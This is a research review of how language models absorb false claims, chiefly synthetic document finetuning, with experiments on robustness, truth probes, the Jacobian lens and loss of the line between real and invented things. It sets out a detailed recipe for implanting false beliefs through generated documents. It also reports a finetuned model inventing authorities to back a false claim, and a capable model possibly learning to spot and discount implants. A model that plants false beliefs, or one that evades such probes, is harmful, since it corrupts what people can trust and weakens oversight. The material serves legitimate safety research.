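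Linear probes showed that the model trained on the first corpus computed both the true and the false answer, whichever agent was speaking. The probes recovered the true answer in 92 to 100 per cent of cases and the false one in 79 to 96 per cent, far more often than the answer to an unrelated operation. The two systems contradicted each other in every equation, but the model learned both and used the agent's name to choose between them. If larger models do the same with text, a contradiction between two bodies of knowledge need not make either one harder to learn, and both could persist, each tied to a different kind of source.

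In this experiment the true and false meanings were equally easy to compute, and Joshi and colleagues left open whether truth might be simpler to model in real text. Krestnikov's results suggest that any such advantage arises because errors are irregular. In a later account by Ravfogel and colleagues, a truth direction forms because false statements cluster, so clues such as writing style aren't needed. But they drew the false attributes in their artificial data at random, and they acknowledge that real falsehoods have their own distribution. Their work therefore doesn't show whether the same direction would form if the false statements were as consistent with each other as the true ones.

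### Organised falsehoods and connected knowledge

In Krestnikov's main experiments, a coherent false rule is easy to learn because little else in the corpus contradicts it. In ordinary mathematics, a student can show that the false rule for brackets is wrong by substituting numbers. Two smaller experiments added similar links to other mathematics. The first added checks to the solutions with coherent errors, and these checks depended on other types of problem. Pair accuracy rose from 47.2 to 70.9 per cent at 3.5M and from 51.4 to 60.5 per cent at 86M. The second added correct problems from other areas of mathematics. When these made up a quarter of the corpus, pair accuracy on derivatives rose from 35 to 56 per cent, but it fell again when they made up half.

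These two results are the only ones from training on contradictory text in which links to other knowledge seem to count against a consistent falsehood, as the resistance prediction requires. They are weak evidence, because Krestnikov measured only pair accuracy, which can rise without any change in the truth's share. Repeating the experiments and measuring that share would be one of the most direct tests of whether links to other knowledge protect a model during training.

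Outside the laboratory, organised text can come from governments. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents six studies of how state control of the media affects models through their training data. In a comparison across countries, models were more favourable towards governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is only a correlation, and state media content isn't necessarily false. But it is consistent and abundant, so any errors in it would not be split or irregular in the ways that could help a model to discount them.

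This suggests that consistency protects a well-connected model against scattered errors but not against organised ones. A stray claim that Jupiter takes 19 years to orbit the Sun fits no pattern, so the model can only memorise it as an exception. Documents that consistently work out the consequences of an inverse cube law do follow an underlying rule, and a model that is good at finding such rules could learn the false law the same way it learned the true one.

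The experiments that train models from scratch leave out an advantage that true claims have in practice. Those models were trained on the true and false systems together, in known proportions, whereas a model being finetuned on false claims has already learned the true law from a vast amount of text. Finetuning then has to override that earlier learning, although the new documents may not state the true law at all.

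## How deeply do models take in false claims taught through documents?

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) further trains an already trained language model on thousands of generated documents written as if a false claim were true. Wang, Griffin and colleagues introduced the current version in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (April 2025) as a possible tool for AI safety. That October, Slocum and colleagues refined it and tested how deeply models hold the resulting beliefs. Under SDF, unlike ROME, a model could resist the false claim by learning to predict the documents without changing its answers about anything else.

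### Writing the documents

Slocum and colleagues' claim that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C) can serve as an example. The usual advice is 350°F (177°C).

The first step is to write a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background, supporting arguments and some of the consequences. Wang and colleagues also write a description of the true version, which they need later for testing. They then reduce the false description to a list of key facts. For each fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks, news articles or academic papers. It then generates specific ideas for each type and writes several documents for each idea. In Slocum and colleagues' version, the documents average about 500 tokens.

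Finally, the language model criticises and rewrites each document. Wang and colleagues first reported that this step greatly strengthened the finetuned model's belief, but they corrected that result in June 2025. Because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had not seen the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues found that one round of revision helps, with no further gain from a second.

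The bug shows that inconsistency makes the documents less effective. Slocum and colleagues revised a set of poor drafts with different aims. Making the drafts consistent with the universe context produced large gains, and so did stating the claim more directly. Making them more realistic helped much less. This fits the results from models trained from scratch, where the truth had an advantage over scattered errors but none over a consistent false rule.

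### Training on them

The researchers take a model that can already hold a conversation and train it to predict the documents token by token, as in its original training. This training alone makes the model bring up the implanted topic where it doesn't belong. For example, a model that had learned false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention the drug when someone asked about careers in health policy.

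Slocum and colleagues take two precautions against this. They put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document and leave it out of the training error. If the tag takes up the first k tokens, the error for a document is

L = −Σₜ₍ₜ>ₖ₎ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The model reads the tag but isn't trained to predict it. Since the tag always comes before a document about baking, the model can learn to associate talking about baking with the tag, while still learning the documents' claims. The second precaution is to mix the 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow set of documents, including ones with the false baking advice, leaves strong biases in a model, and that mixing in ordinary text mostly removes them.

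The training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Slocum and colleagues normally use a rank of 64, so B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, the correction has about 1 million adjustable numbers, compared with 67 million in W.

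Even a rank-1 LoRA adapter can implant a claim, but it needs ten passes through the documents instead of one. ROME's change is also rank-one, so its low rank is unlikely to be the main reason its edits are shallow. However, ROME changes only a single matrix, whereas LoRA usually adjusts many. ROME also computes its change from one statement, while SDF learns its changes from thousands of different texts.

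A full set of synthetic documents costs around $80 to generate and contains about 20 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the roughly 15 trillion used in Llama 3's original training. Models typically begin to favor a false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. By 10,000, they strongly favor the more plausible claims, while their preference for the least plausible ones keeps growing up to 40,000.

### Twenty-four claims and three methods

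Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They sorted the claims into four classes:

| Class | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Cakes bake at 450°F; gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Events before the model's training data ended | 5 | Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf |
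| Events after it ended | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

The researchers compared SDF with two other methods. The first was a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that a model reads before a conversation starts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 of these, each meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best. The second was AlphaEdit, the editing method that tries to protect existing facts.

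AlphaEdit's poor results below partly reflect its input format. It needs each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, which suits a detailed story badly. The researchers had to split each universe context into single sentences and rewrite them to fit. If a rewritten sentence was too short, such as one that gave the result of a vote without naming the vote, the model could not link it to the others. If it was too long, the key that AlphaEdit extracted captured the surrounding words as well as the subject. Adding more rewrites of each sentence did not consistently help.

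### Does the model use the claim?

Three of the tests measure generality, using questions and tasks that don't mention the claim. In the downstream tasks, the model does a job for which the claim matters, such as writing code for a smart oven or building a web page with a sample recipe. The causal implication questions are about a direct consequence of the claim, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment. The third test uses Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of a quantity that depends on the claim through several steps. For example, Slocum and colleagues expect a model estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance budget to reason about how long an oven lasts, which depends on how hot it runs. Claude 4 Sonnet judges whether each answer better fits the false version of the claim or the true one.

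SDF and prompting both did well on all three tests, although less so on downstream tasks involving egregious claims. AlphaEdit mostly failed. SDF's success on downstream tasks is notable because a request for working code looks nothing like the training documents. The inverse cube law even affected a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The absorption prediction implies this kind of spread for a claim with many related facts.

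The scores need careful interpretation because the researchers exclude answers that the judge finds ambiguous. Under the judge's instructions, a Fermi estimate is ambiguous if it contains no detail specific to either version. A model that made 40 estimates and mentioned a baking temperature in only 10 of them, each time 450°F, would score 100 per cent. The instructions for causal implications are stricter, since an answer that leaves out the false details usually counts as favouring the true version.

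A model can also give the right kind of answer without working anything out. One of the subtle claims is that traders unconsciously prefer prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. Slocum and colleagues asked for an estimate of the yearly tuition revenue from graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The SDF model estimated $66 million, the prompted model $23 million and the AlphaEdit model $23.4 million. The SDF model explained the demand for such programmes by citing an invented brain-scanning study and a hedge fund whose predictions had improved by 23 per cent, both taken straight from the universe context.

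The false claim had clearly affected the model's answers on a remote subject, but the model may only have been recalling details from its training documents. The universe context for each claim already includes some of its consequences, and the 40,000 documents elaborate on them. A model could answer a question about ovens wearing out because it had read about ovens wearing out, without connecting temperature to wear. To rule this out, researchers would have to keep a consequence out of every document and then test for it.

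*What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes to examine related beliefs more directly in two smaller Llama models. In the 3-billion-parameter model, related beliefs moved in the expected direction, but unrelated beliefs that should have stayed the same also moved. In the 8-billion-parameter model, unrelated beliefs were more stable, but related ones did not always move much.

### Why variety matters

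Slocum and colleagues tested whether using more varied documents helps. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. The least varied set contained only paraphrases of the universe context, while the most varied set drew on a wide range of document types and ideas.

Variety made little difference when the researchers asked about the claim directly. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases could give the new baking temperature about as reliably as one trained on 40,000 varied documents. But variety greatly improved performance on the tests of generality. In a related experiment, the researchers repeated a smaller set of documents for the same number of training steps. Models still took in the more plausible claims just as well. But for an egregious claim about a supposedly widespread programming habit, cutting the number of distinct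 documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced the share of direct answers that agreed with the claim from 80 to 50 per cent.

Slocum and colleagues conclude that variety forces a model to integrate the claim with what it already knows. This is plausible because a model can predict paraphrases well by learning one pattern of words. If the temperature appears in an oven manual, a news story and a safety course, the texts share the temperature but not the wording, so it's more efficient to learn the temperature once and use it everywhere. But varied documents also cover more of the tested subjects, which alone could explain the improvement.

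The evidence on how deeply models take in false claims is mixed. Slocum and colleagues trained their models only on English documents, yet the models agreed with the false claims just as often when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean, which the documents' coverage can't explain. Qin and colleagues, by contrast, found that edits made in one language mostly failed to transfer to another. However, Slocum and colleagues' translated questions asked about the claims directly, so they don't test whether the claims' consequences also transferred.

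Work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that whether models use an implanted claim depends on which situations the documents cover. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026) describes models that could recall a claim when asked but did not use it in later tasks. For example, a model trained on documents saying that European regulators prefer a cautious style of programming might not apply that preference when reorganising code written in the language TypeScript. The models used a claim more often when the documents were about situations closer to the task, such as reorganising TypeScript code under European rules. This should have made little difference if the models had integrated the claim well.

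Variety is also hard to achieve, because language models tend to repeat themselves. At one point the Apollo researchers found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in their synthetic documents. They dealt with this by listing things to avoid in the generation prompt and supplying random names.

### Does the claim survive a challenge?

Slocum and colleagues measured robustness by asking open questions about each claim, then repeating them under three kinds of pressure. In one version, they told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they showed it a passage that agreed with the claim and asked it to find what was false. In the third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns.

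The instruction to doubt only slightly reduced the SDF models' agreement with the false claims, but it substantially reduced agreement in the prompted models. One published example concerns a 2022 Kansas referendum on removing the right to abortion from the state constitution. Voters rejected the amendment, but the implanted claim was that it passed by 52 to 48 per cent. When told to rely on its own judgement, the prompted model answered that the amendment had failed, but the SDF model repeated the invented result. The model edited with AlphaEdit also gave the true result.

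SDF models also usually failed to find the error in a passage that agreed with the claim, and they held their position in debate, where prompted models often gave in. The egregious claims were the exception. After training on the inverse cube law, for example, a model used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Wang and colleagues had seen the same inconsistency in another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which solved a problem with the inverse cube law but recognised the true law when given descriptions of both and asked to choose.

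This outcome is stranger than either prediction. The model applied the new law to problems rather than only reciting it, but rejected it when asked whether it was true. The documents had made the false law the default for ordinary questions without erasing the inverse square law, and asking the model to judge the claim was enough for it to return to the correct law.

Debate is a weaker test than it sounds. In the published Kansas debate, the opponent argues only that such a narrow win could not have had such large effects, and never tells the SDF model that the amendment failed. That objection would also be unconvincing if the amendment had passed. A model can also do well in a debate just by keeping its position regardless of the opponent's arguments.

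Slocum and colleagues therefore tried two stronger challenges. In one, they presented the model with facts about the world that contradicted the implanted claim. Most models kept the claim and explained the conflict away, often with vague remarks about the need for nuance. This bears on whether connections between facts protect a model from false claims, because these models used their knowledge to reconcile the two sides instead of rejecting the implanted claim.

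Evidence worked much better than argument. In the other challenge, the researchers simulated a web search that returned a full description of the true version, and agreement with the implanted claim fell substantially. But when the search returned the false version, an unmodified model moved towards the falsehood to a similar degree for most types of claim. By this comparison, implanted claims resemble the models' ordinary knowledge, which an authoritative document can override about as easily.

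### More time to think

A model that reasons at length before answering has more opportunity to detect contradictions. Slocum and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing, using six of the claims: two egregious, two subtle, and two about events from before its training data ended.

The researchers lengthened the model's reasoning in four ways. They asked it for up to 30 steps of thought, for increasingly rigorous analysis, or to think aloud as if it had anywhere from five seconds to a full working day. They also forced the reasoning to an exact length by cutting it off or preventing it from ending. Every version told the model to think critically and look for conflicts with other facts, but none consistently reduced its agreement with the false claims. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens, or roughly two pages, because beyond that the model only repeated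 itself.

In one cake example, the model noted that 350°F is common advice, weighed it against 450°F and chose 450°F. The model made such comparisons occasionally, and it changed its position in at most 10 per cent of its reasoning traces. When it did, it tended to move towards the truth if the false claim was egregious and away from it if the claim was more plausible.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the implanted beliefs may really be robust to longer reasoning, or that the model may never have learned to use reasoning to question its own beliefs, because its training rewarded other things. The evidence favours the second explanation, because the model rarely changed its answer whether it began with the false claim or the truth. If it generally sticks with its first answer, the result is little evidence of how deeply it holds a particular claim. Future training might teach models to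 question their beliefs more, though Slocum and colleagues think this could remain a niche skill that developers have little reason to train. Their test covered only one model and short reasoning, so it is weak evidence about systems that reason for much longer.

### Where the effects fade

Other researchers have found that SDF has a much smaller effect on answers to related questions than Slocum and colleagues found. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compares two kinds of training. In the first, the researchers finetuned models on conversations in which one side expressed liberal or conservative views. This affected the models' answers to direct political questions most, and the effect weakened as questions moved further in meaning from those topics, such as to a broader worldview. The training still affected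 the models' behaviour on a separate task that measured gender bias.

The second kind was SDF, with documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The finetuned models expressed different attitudes when asked directly about these subjects, but their answers to loosely related questions and their behaviour on downstream tasks did not change.

These results may not contradict each other. The ICML researchers measured attitudes, and facts about an industry don't determine how a model should feel about it or what it should do, but a model can put a claimed oven temperature into a recipe. The difference in scoring also matters, because Slocum and colleagues leave out answers that don't clearly favour either version, and a model that ignored the claim might give many such answers.

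The format of the training texts is another possible cause. *From Style to Facts* (2025), a large set of finetuning experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 models, reports that knowledge generalised much better from questions and answers than from documents or articles. Slocum and colleagues found no such gap. They also generated conversations about their claims, including one in which an assistant names a real baking textbook to support the 450°F rule. The conversations worked as well as documents when models were trained on both sides, and less well when they were trained only on the assistant's replies.

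The precautions against irrelevant mentions may also keep models from bringing up the implanted claims where they are relevant. The Apollo researchers dropped the tag, and in some experiments the ordinary web pages, because they wanted their models to mention the claims without being asked. How far a claim spreads therefore depends partly on how the model was trained, and a failure to spread need not mean that the model's other knowledge prevented it.

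### Believing, pretending and following

A model could pass all these tests by acting as if a claim were true while still treating it as false. Slocum and colleagues tried to rule this out with a control: they told an unmodified model to pretend that the false claim was true. This model did well on direct questions, so doing well on them is weak evidence that a model isn't pretending. When they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning, its agreement with the claim fell sharply.

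They then devised situations in which giving the false answer would cause real harm. Because the model had been trained to avoid harm, this should make it stop pretending. The pretending model agreed with the false claim much less often than the SDF model did, both for subtle claims and for claims about events before the training cutoff. This is good evidence that, for these two kinds of claims, SDF does more than teach a model to pretend. The result is less reassuring about egregious claims, such as the cake and gravity claims, for which the belief had already proved fragile in other tests.

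Fabien Roger, who also worked on the original SDF study, and Ananya Sutradhar argue more generally in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) that behavioural tests can't distinguish between a model believing a claim and having just learned to follow it. Their own method shows why. They finetuned one model on documents about thousands of different false claims, putting the relevant claim in a marked section of the prompt before each document. When they later put a new claim there, the model often treated it as something it knew.

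The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers in which the model acts on the claim without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions about claims that were not in the training data, the rate was 9 per cent for the original model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. It rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and to 86 per cent after 10,000. In one case, the model built a false claim into a debugging task, invented authorities to support it and dismissed the true version as outdated.

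Sutradhar and Roger also applied ordinary SDF to 25 of the claims, training a separate model on each. The model that read its claims from the prompt did nearly as well as these models on causal implications and Fermi estimates, except for events after its training data ended. Its weights contained nothing about those particular claims. Good scores on generality could therefore come from a learned habit of following whatever appears in the right place in the prompt.

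The two methods differed more when the models were challenged. When a question assumed the true version, the ordinary SDF models contradicted it more often in every class of claim. They also resisted better when a user pushed back twice. This advantage may not last once developers train for it. Sutradhar and Roger added a round of training that rewarded the model for acting on a claim without citing the prompt, and the model then resisted pushback better. They warn that such training makes the behavioural scores harder to trust, because it optimises what the tests measure.

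*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether SDF has worked is essentially the same as checking whether a model holds any given belief, implanted or not, and that the answer can vary with context in both cases.

Sutradhar and Roger's results also suggest a less flattering explanation for the robustness of SDF. They asked each model whether various things were real or fictional and recorded the probability p that it gave to "real". Their score is the difference between two averages:

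S = mean p(real things) − mean p(fictional things)

A model that perfectly distinguished real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts and an invented river, would score 1, and one that could not tell them apart would score 0. Ordinary SDF damaged this ability, even though each model had learned only one false claim and its scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning had barely changed. The model trained on thousands of claims, each stated in the prompt, kept most of this ability.

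An implanted claim may therefore hold firm partly because the training weakened the model's general ability to tell true from false. The recipe was simpler than Slocum and colleagues' and the models much smaller, so the damage may be less severe in a 70-billion-parameter model. But if it occurs there too, a model that defends the 450°F cake claim may have become worse at recognising falsehoods in general, as well as having learned this one.

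## Are implanted falsehoods represented like genuine knowledge?

A model that gives 450°F as the baking temperature for a cake might have stored that claim with the rest of its knowledge of baking, or it might have stored it separately, without changing the rest. Its answers alone can't show which, so several groups have compared a model's activations for implanted claims with its activations for ordinary facts. These comparisons are hard to interpret because finetuning can change how a model represents truth as well as which claims it represents as true, and either could change the result.

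### What a standard truth probe finds

Slocum and colleagues trained a linear truth probe on each modified 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using 200 true and false answers to multiple-choice questions unrelated to the implanted claims. They then applied the probe to questions whose two options were the implanted claim and the truth. One asked for the equation of gravitational attraction, with the inverse square law as option A and the inverse cube law as option B. They filled in a letter as the model's reply and recorded the activations at that letter. They counted an implant as successful only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

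By this measure, SDF succeeded with most claims but did worse with egregious ones. The probe now classified the original truth as false, so the models had not merely gained a second acceptable answer.

Convincing system prompts did about as well, which is hard to interpret because prompted models often dropped the same claims when challenged. A prompt may really change what a model treats as true for the length of a conversation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* makes this argument, and concludes that a model that contradicts what it said in another context may be honest in both. The result could also depend on where the probe takes its reading. By the time the model processes the answer letter, it may have worked out which letter it would choose. A probe could then score well by detecting agreement with that choice, and it would add little to asking the model.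 Slocum and colleagues did find one difference: when they warned the models that they had been finetuned on something false, the probe's agreement with the implanted claims fell further in the prompted models than in the SDF models.

However, finetuning can change what a model says with little effect on a probe's scores. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters such as Charles Darwin. They used a probe to score false statements that the character would have accepted, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Finetuning on 300 in-character answers made the model identify itself as the character 98 per cent of the time, but raised the score of these statements by only 0.05. The result did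 not change significantly when they moved the statements from the user's message to the model's own reply, which counts somewhat against the idea that a probe applied to the reply only measures agreement with the model's answer.

The standard probe distinguishes a model playing a part from one treating a claim as fact, but it can't separate claims the model has absorbed from claims it has just read in a persuasive prompt.

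### A stricter probe

A standard probe tests whether an implanted claim looks more like the truths or the falsehoods in the probe's training data. Slocum and colleagues also tested whether anything distinguishes implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones together in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that needed less compute, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. Each of these 60 subjects had its own set of true and false statements. They trained a probe on 59 subjects, labelling each statement by whether it was actually true, and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every subject.

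To succeed, the probe has to find a direction that identifies implanted falsehoods and still classifies ordinary knowledge correctly. The implanted truths prevent it from succeeding just by detecting that a claim came from synthetic documents, or that the model had learned it recently, which earlier work suggests a linear probe can do.

The probe caught most of the falsehoods, but it missed every claim about events after the model's training data ended. It also missed three of the five claims about earlier events, a group that includes the golfer's refusal to join LIV Golf. When the researchers removed the implanted truths from the probe's training data, it caught more of the claims about earlier events but still none about later ones. SDF therefore leaves a detectable trace of its documents, but that trace is not enough to identify every false claim.

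The later events were likely to pass because the original model had no information about them for the documents to displace. The three earlier events are better evidence because the model's original training data contradicted them.

Slocum and colleagues describe the claims that passed as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The probe is never trained on the claim it is tested on, so it can detect a falsehood only by features that other implanted falsehoods share. A claim that differed from genuine knowledge in a way unique to that claim would also pass.

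### Different without being disbelieved

The claims that the probe flagged share something in the model's activations, but it is not necessarily disbelief. To identify it, Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers interpret each direction, or feature, by reading the texts that activate it most. Slocum and colleagues trained a mass-mean version of the strict probe, compared its direction with each feature, and examined the 20 closest matches.

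Some of these features belong in a truth probe. One responded to false statements about history and geography, such as Toronto being the capital of Canada, and counted against a claim being true. Another responded to conspiracy theories, and a few of the implanted claims resemble these, including one that the Berlin Wall was not real.

Other features were harder to connect with truth. Two that counted towards a claim being true responded to things being normal, conventional or cautious. One was active on discussions of ordinary data points rather than outliers, and the other on characters who avoid risks. Slocum and colleagues trace this to the style of the synthetic documents, which tend to present a claim as startling but true and use words for surprise, shock and unexpectedness much more often than ordinary web pages do. A probe can therefore separate many implanted falsehoods from truths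 by how startling the documents made them sound.

The implanted truths also came from synthetic documents, but this control probably removed only part of the difference in style, because a language model is less likely to call something astonishing when it is widely known.

A feature that responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as what would happen if someone threw a baseball at 90 per cent of the speed of light, also counted against a claim. This is more suggestive, because a model that represents an inverse cube law as hypothetical has kept it separate from its knowledge of physics. But one feature among 20 is weak evidence of this, and the documents may simply have contained a lot of "what if" reasoning.

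The trace could still matter even if it is unrelated to doubt now. Slocum and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable model that knew about SDF could learn to recognise the trace and infer that the claims carrying it are false.

### How much a score depends on wording

A truth probe should classify a statement the same way however it is phrased, as Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief require. The probes applied to implanted claims don't do this reliably.

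The format of a statement affects how a probe classifies it. When Slocum and colleagues replaced their multiple-choice questions with short conversations in which an assistant stated either the claim or the truth, the probe classified the implanted claims as true less often. It also classified many of the false conversations as true in the unmodified model, which had never seen the synthetic documents. The probe was evidently worse at recognising falsehood in this format, so the lower figure is weak evidence about the implants. Sturgeon and colleagues found that conversational formatting shifts a probe's scores as a whole, so they report only differences between scores.

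Probe scores are also still inconsistent under negation. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, reports average probe scores for sets of statements and for their negations. If the scores are probabilities, the two averages should add up to about 1. The sums range from 0.87 to 0.98 in the unmodified 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.88 to 1.23 in the 3-billion-parameter model. Before any training on the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where one is, the smaller model's probe gave it a score of 0.68, which is hard to interpret as the model's confidence.

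Finetuning can rotate a model's truth direction. Sturgeon and colleagues compared an ordinary Llama 70B with a version that narrow finetuning had made broadly misaligned. The probes they trained on the two models had a cosine similarity of 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees, so a probe trained on the original model would only partly match the truth direction in the modified one. The LessWrong study found a smaller rotation after SDF, with similarities consistently above 0.8.

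Asking the model directly doesn't avoid the problem. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, tried 15 ways of asking a model whether something exists. With "Is X real or imaginary? It is", the unmodified Qwen3-14B rated real things 92 percentage points more likely to be real, on average, than made-up ones. With "In truth, X is", followed by "real" or "not real", there was no difference. They averaged over the seven wordings that worked on two families of models. This makes their measurements steadier, but the differences between wordings show how easily a single badly chosen one could make a model look as if it couldn't tell real things from made-up ones.

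Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that truth probes may track something close to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Confusing the two would be a serious error for an implanted claim, because training on 40,000 documents makes the claim likely to appear whether or not the model has connected it to anything else.

### Looking for doubt with the Jacobian lens

A different approach is to look for signs of doubt in words. At the end of its computation, a language model converts the last layer's activations into a score for every token. The logit lens, an older technique, applies the same conversion to an earlier layer to see which words the activations there already favour. This works imperfectly because earlier layers don't encode things in quite the same way as the last one. The Jacobian lens adds a translation step:

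s = U · norm(J h)

Here h is the activation at a middle layer, and J is a matrix that estimates how much a small change in each number in h would change each number in the last layer. The function norm rescales the result, and U turns it into scores, s, for all the tokens. If J were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens.

Sutradhar and Roger fitted the lens on Qwen3-8B with 24 short texts on general subjects. At each position, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens expressed falsity, such as "wrong", "untrue" and "mistaken". They included Chinese equivalents because Qwen often uses Chinese internally. They put a claim in a marked section of the prompt and counted these tokens just after the model had read it, before any question. The table gives the averages over the middle layers.

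| Model | Claim in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF on a single claim | The claim it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF on a single claim | Claims implanted in other models | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned | False | 0.013 |

The third and fourth rows are the most direct internal evidence that models represent implanted falsehoods like genuine knowledge. After SDF, a model's activations show no more sign of doubt about the implanted claim than the original model's show about a true one. They still show signs of doubt about other falsehoods, but less than the original model's do, which may mean that training on one false claim weakens the response to others.

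The last two rows show why a low count isn't enough. The prompt-conditioned model learned, from documents about roughly a thousand false claims, to act on whatever appears in the marked section. Its weights contain nothing about the claims in this test, yet its counts are almost as low as those of a model trained on 10,000 documents about the claim.

In a further check, Sutradhar and Roger put simple false statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection in the prompt. The original model averaged 1.46 falsity words when a statement was in the marked section and 1.74 when it was elsewhere. The prompt-conditioned models averaged at most 0.01 inside the section and a little over 0.3 outside it. This suggests that training weakened the signal everywhere and almost completely removed it in the marked section, where the training documents' claims always appeared. Refitting the lens on each trained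 model gave the same results, so the signal had not just moved to where the original lens couldn't detect it.

Sutradhar and Roger had a user contradict the model twice to test whether claims with lower falsity counts were harder to dislodge. If they were, the lens might still be measuring something useful. In the prompt-conditioned model, a claim's falsity count had no relation to how often the model stuck to it (a rank correlation of 0.03). After the extra round of training that rewarded the model for using a claim without citing the prompt, the model stuck to claims with higher counts less often (a correlation of −0.37). The lens can also miss doubt that doesn't appear as one of the listed words.

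Sutradhar and Roger did not train against the lens, so it is a more independent check than the behavioural scores, which the extra training targeted directly. But a developer who included the lens in the reward would lose that check too, because a model can stop producing words for doubt without believing the falsehood any more than before.

Documents alone were also not enough for prompt-conditioned training, because the model then asserted false claims even when the marked section was missing. The researchers added some documents with true claims, so that the model would not learn to treat the section as a sign of falsehood. They also added ordinary requests answered by the original model, so that the new model would behave normally when the section was empty or irrelevant. The method worked less well on a larger model with 27 billion parameters. That model acted on claims in about 90 per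 cent of simple tests, but it usually named the prompt as its source, which showed that it was following the prompt. It acted on claims without naming the prompt in at most 20 per cent of tests.

### Damage to the line between true and false

A model can come to represent an implanted claim like a true one either because it now treats that claim as true or because it distinguishes less clearly between true and false statements in general. The LessWrong study looked for the second effect in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, trained on documents for three of Slocum and colleagues' egregious claims and, for comparison, on three ordinary collections of text. A mass-mean probe then scored 40 simple statements unrelated to the training, such as "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games". The table shows the average scores in the 8B model.

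| Finetuning data | True statements | False statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False claims about baking cakes | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| An invented dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics that varies with location | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Travel-booking dialogues | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Conversations with an assistant | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

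*What happens when you train models on false facts* concludes that exposure to false facts specifically makes truth and falsehood harder to separate. The last row weakens this conclusion, because ordinary mathematics problems reduced the difference by 0.13, more than the false claims about cakes did. The amount of text may also matter. The cake, planet and mathematics claims were taught with 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000 documents, and the reduction in the 8B model grew in the same order. Training on a large amount of text unlike ordinary conversation would explain the pattern about as well as falsehood does.

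Questions about what exists give stronger evidence of damage. In Sutradhar and Roger's test, the original Qwen3-8B gave invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, an average probability of 0.8 per cent of being real. In models given ordinary SDF on a single false claim, the average was 34.3 per cent, while the probability for real things hardly changed. These models' separation score for invented things fell from 0.938 to 0.620, while the prompt-conditioned model scored 0.842. For famous fictional things such as Hogwarts, the score fell only from 0.992 to 0.925.

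Nutter and colleagues call this loss reality drift, and found it in larger models. They trained the models on documents about AI systems with odd hidden behaviours, with invented companies and products as background. After this training, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55 per cent chance of being real, up from 1 per cent. The gap between the probabilities given to real and made-up things shrank from 87 percentage points to 31 in Qwen3-14B, and from 78 to 23 in Llama 3.3 70B. Training on five ordinary false claims reduced Qwen's gap less, from 87 points to 67.

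Linear probes confirmed that the gap between real and made-up things had narrowed. In Qwen, the probe's average for real things fell from 76 to 60 per cent, while its average for made-up things rose only from 45 to 50. On the direct questions, by contrast, the gap had narrowed mainly because made-up things gained credit. The LessWrong study's results were also mixed, as scores for true statements fell in the 8B model and scores for false ones rose in the 3B model. Finetuning can shift all of a probe's scores at once, so the size of the gap is probably more reliable than the direction in which either set of scores moved.

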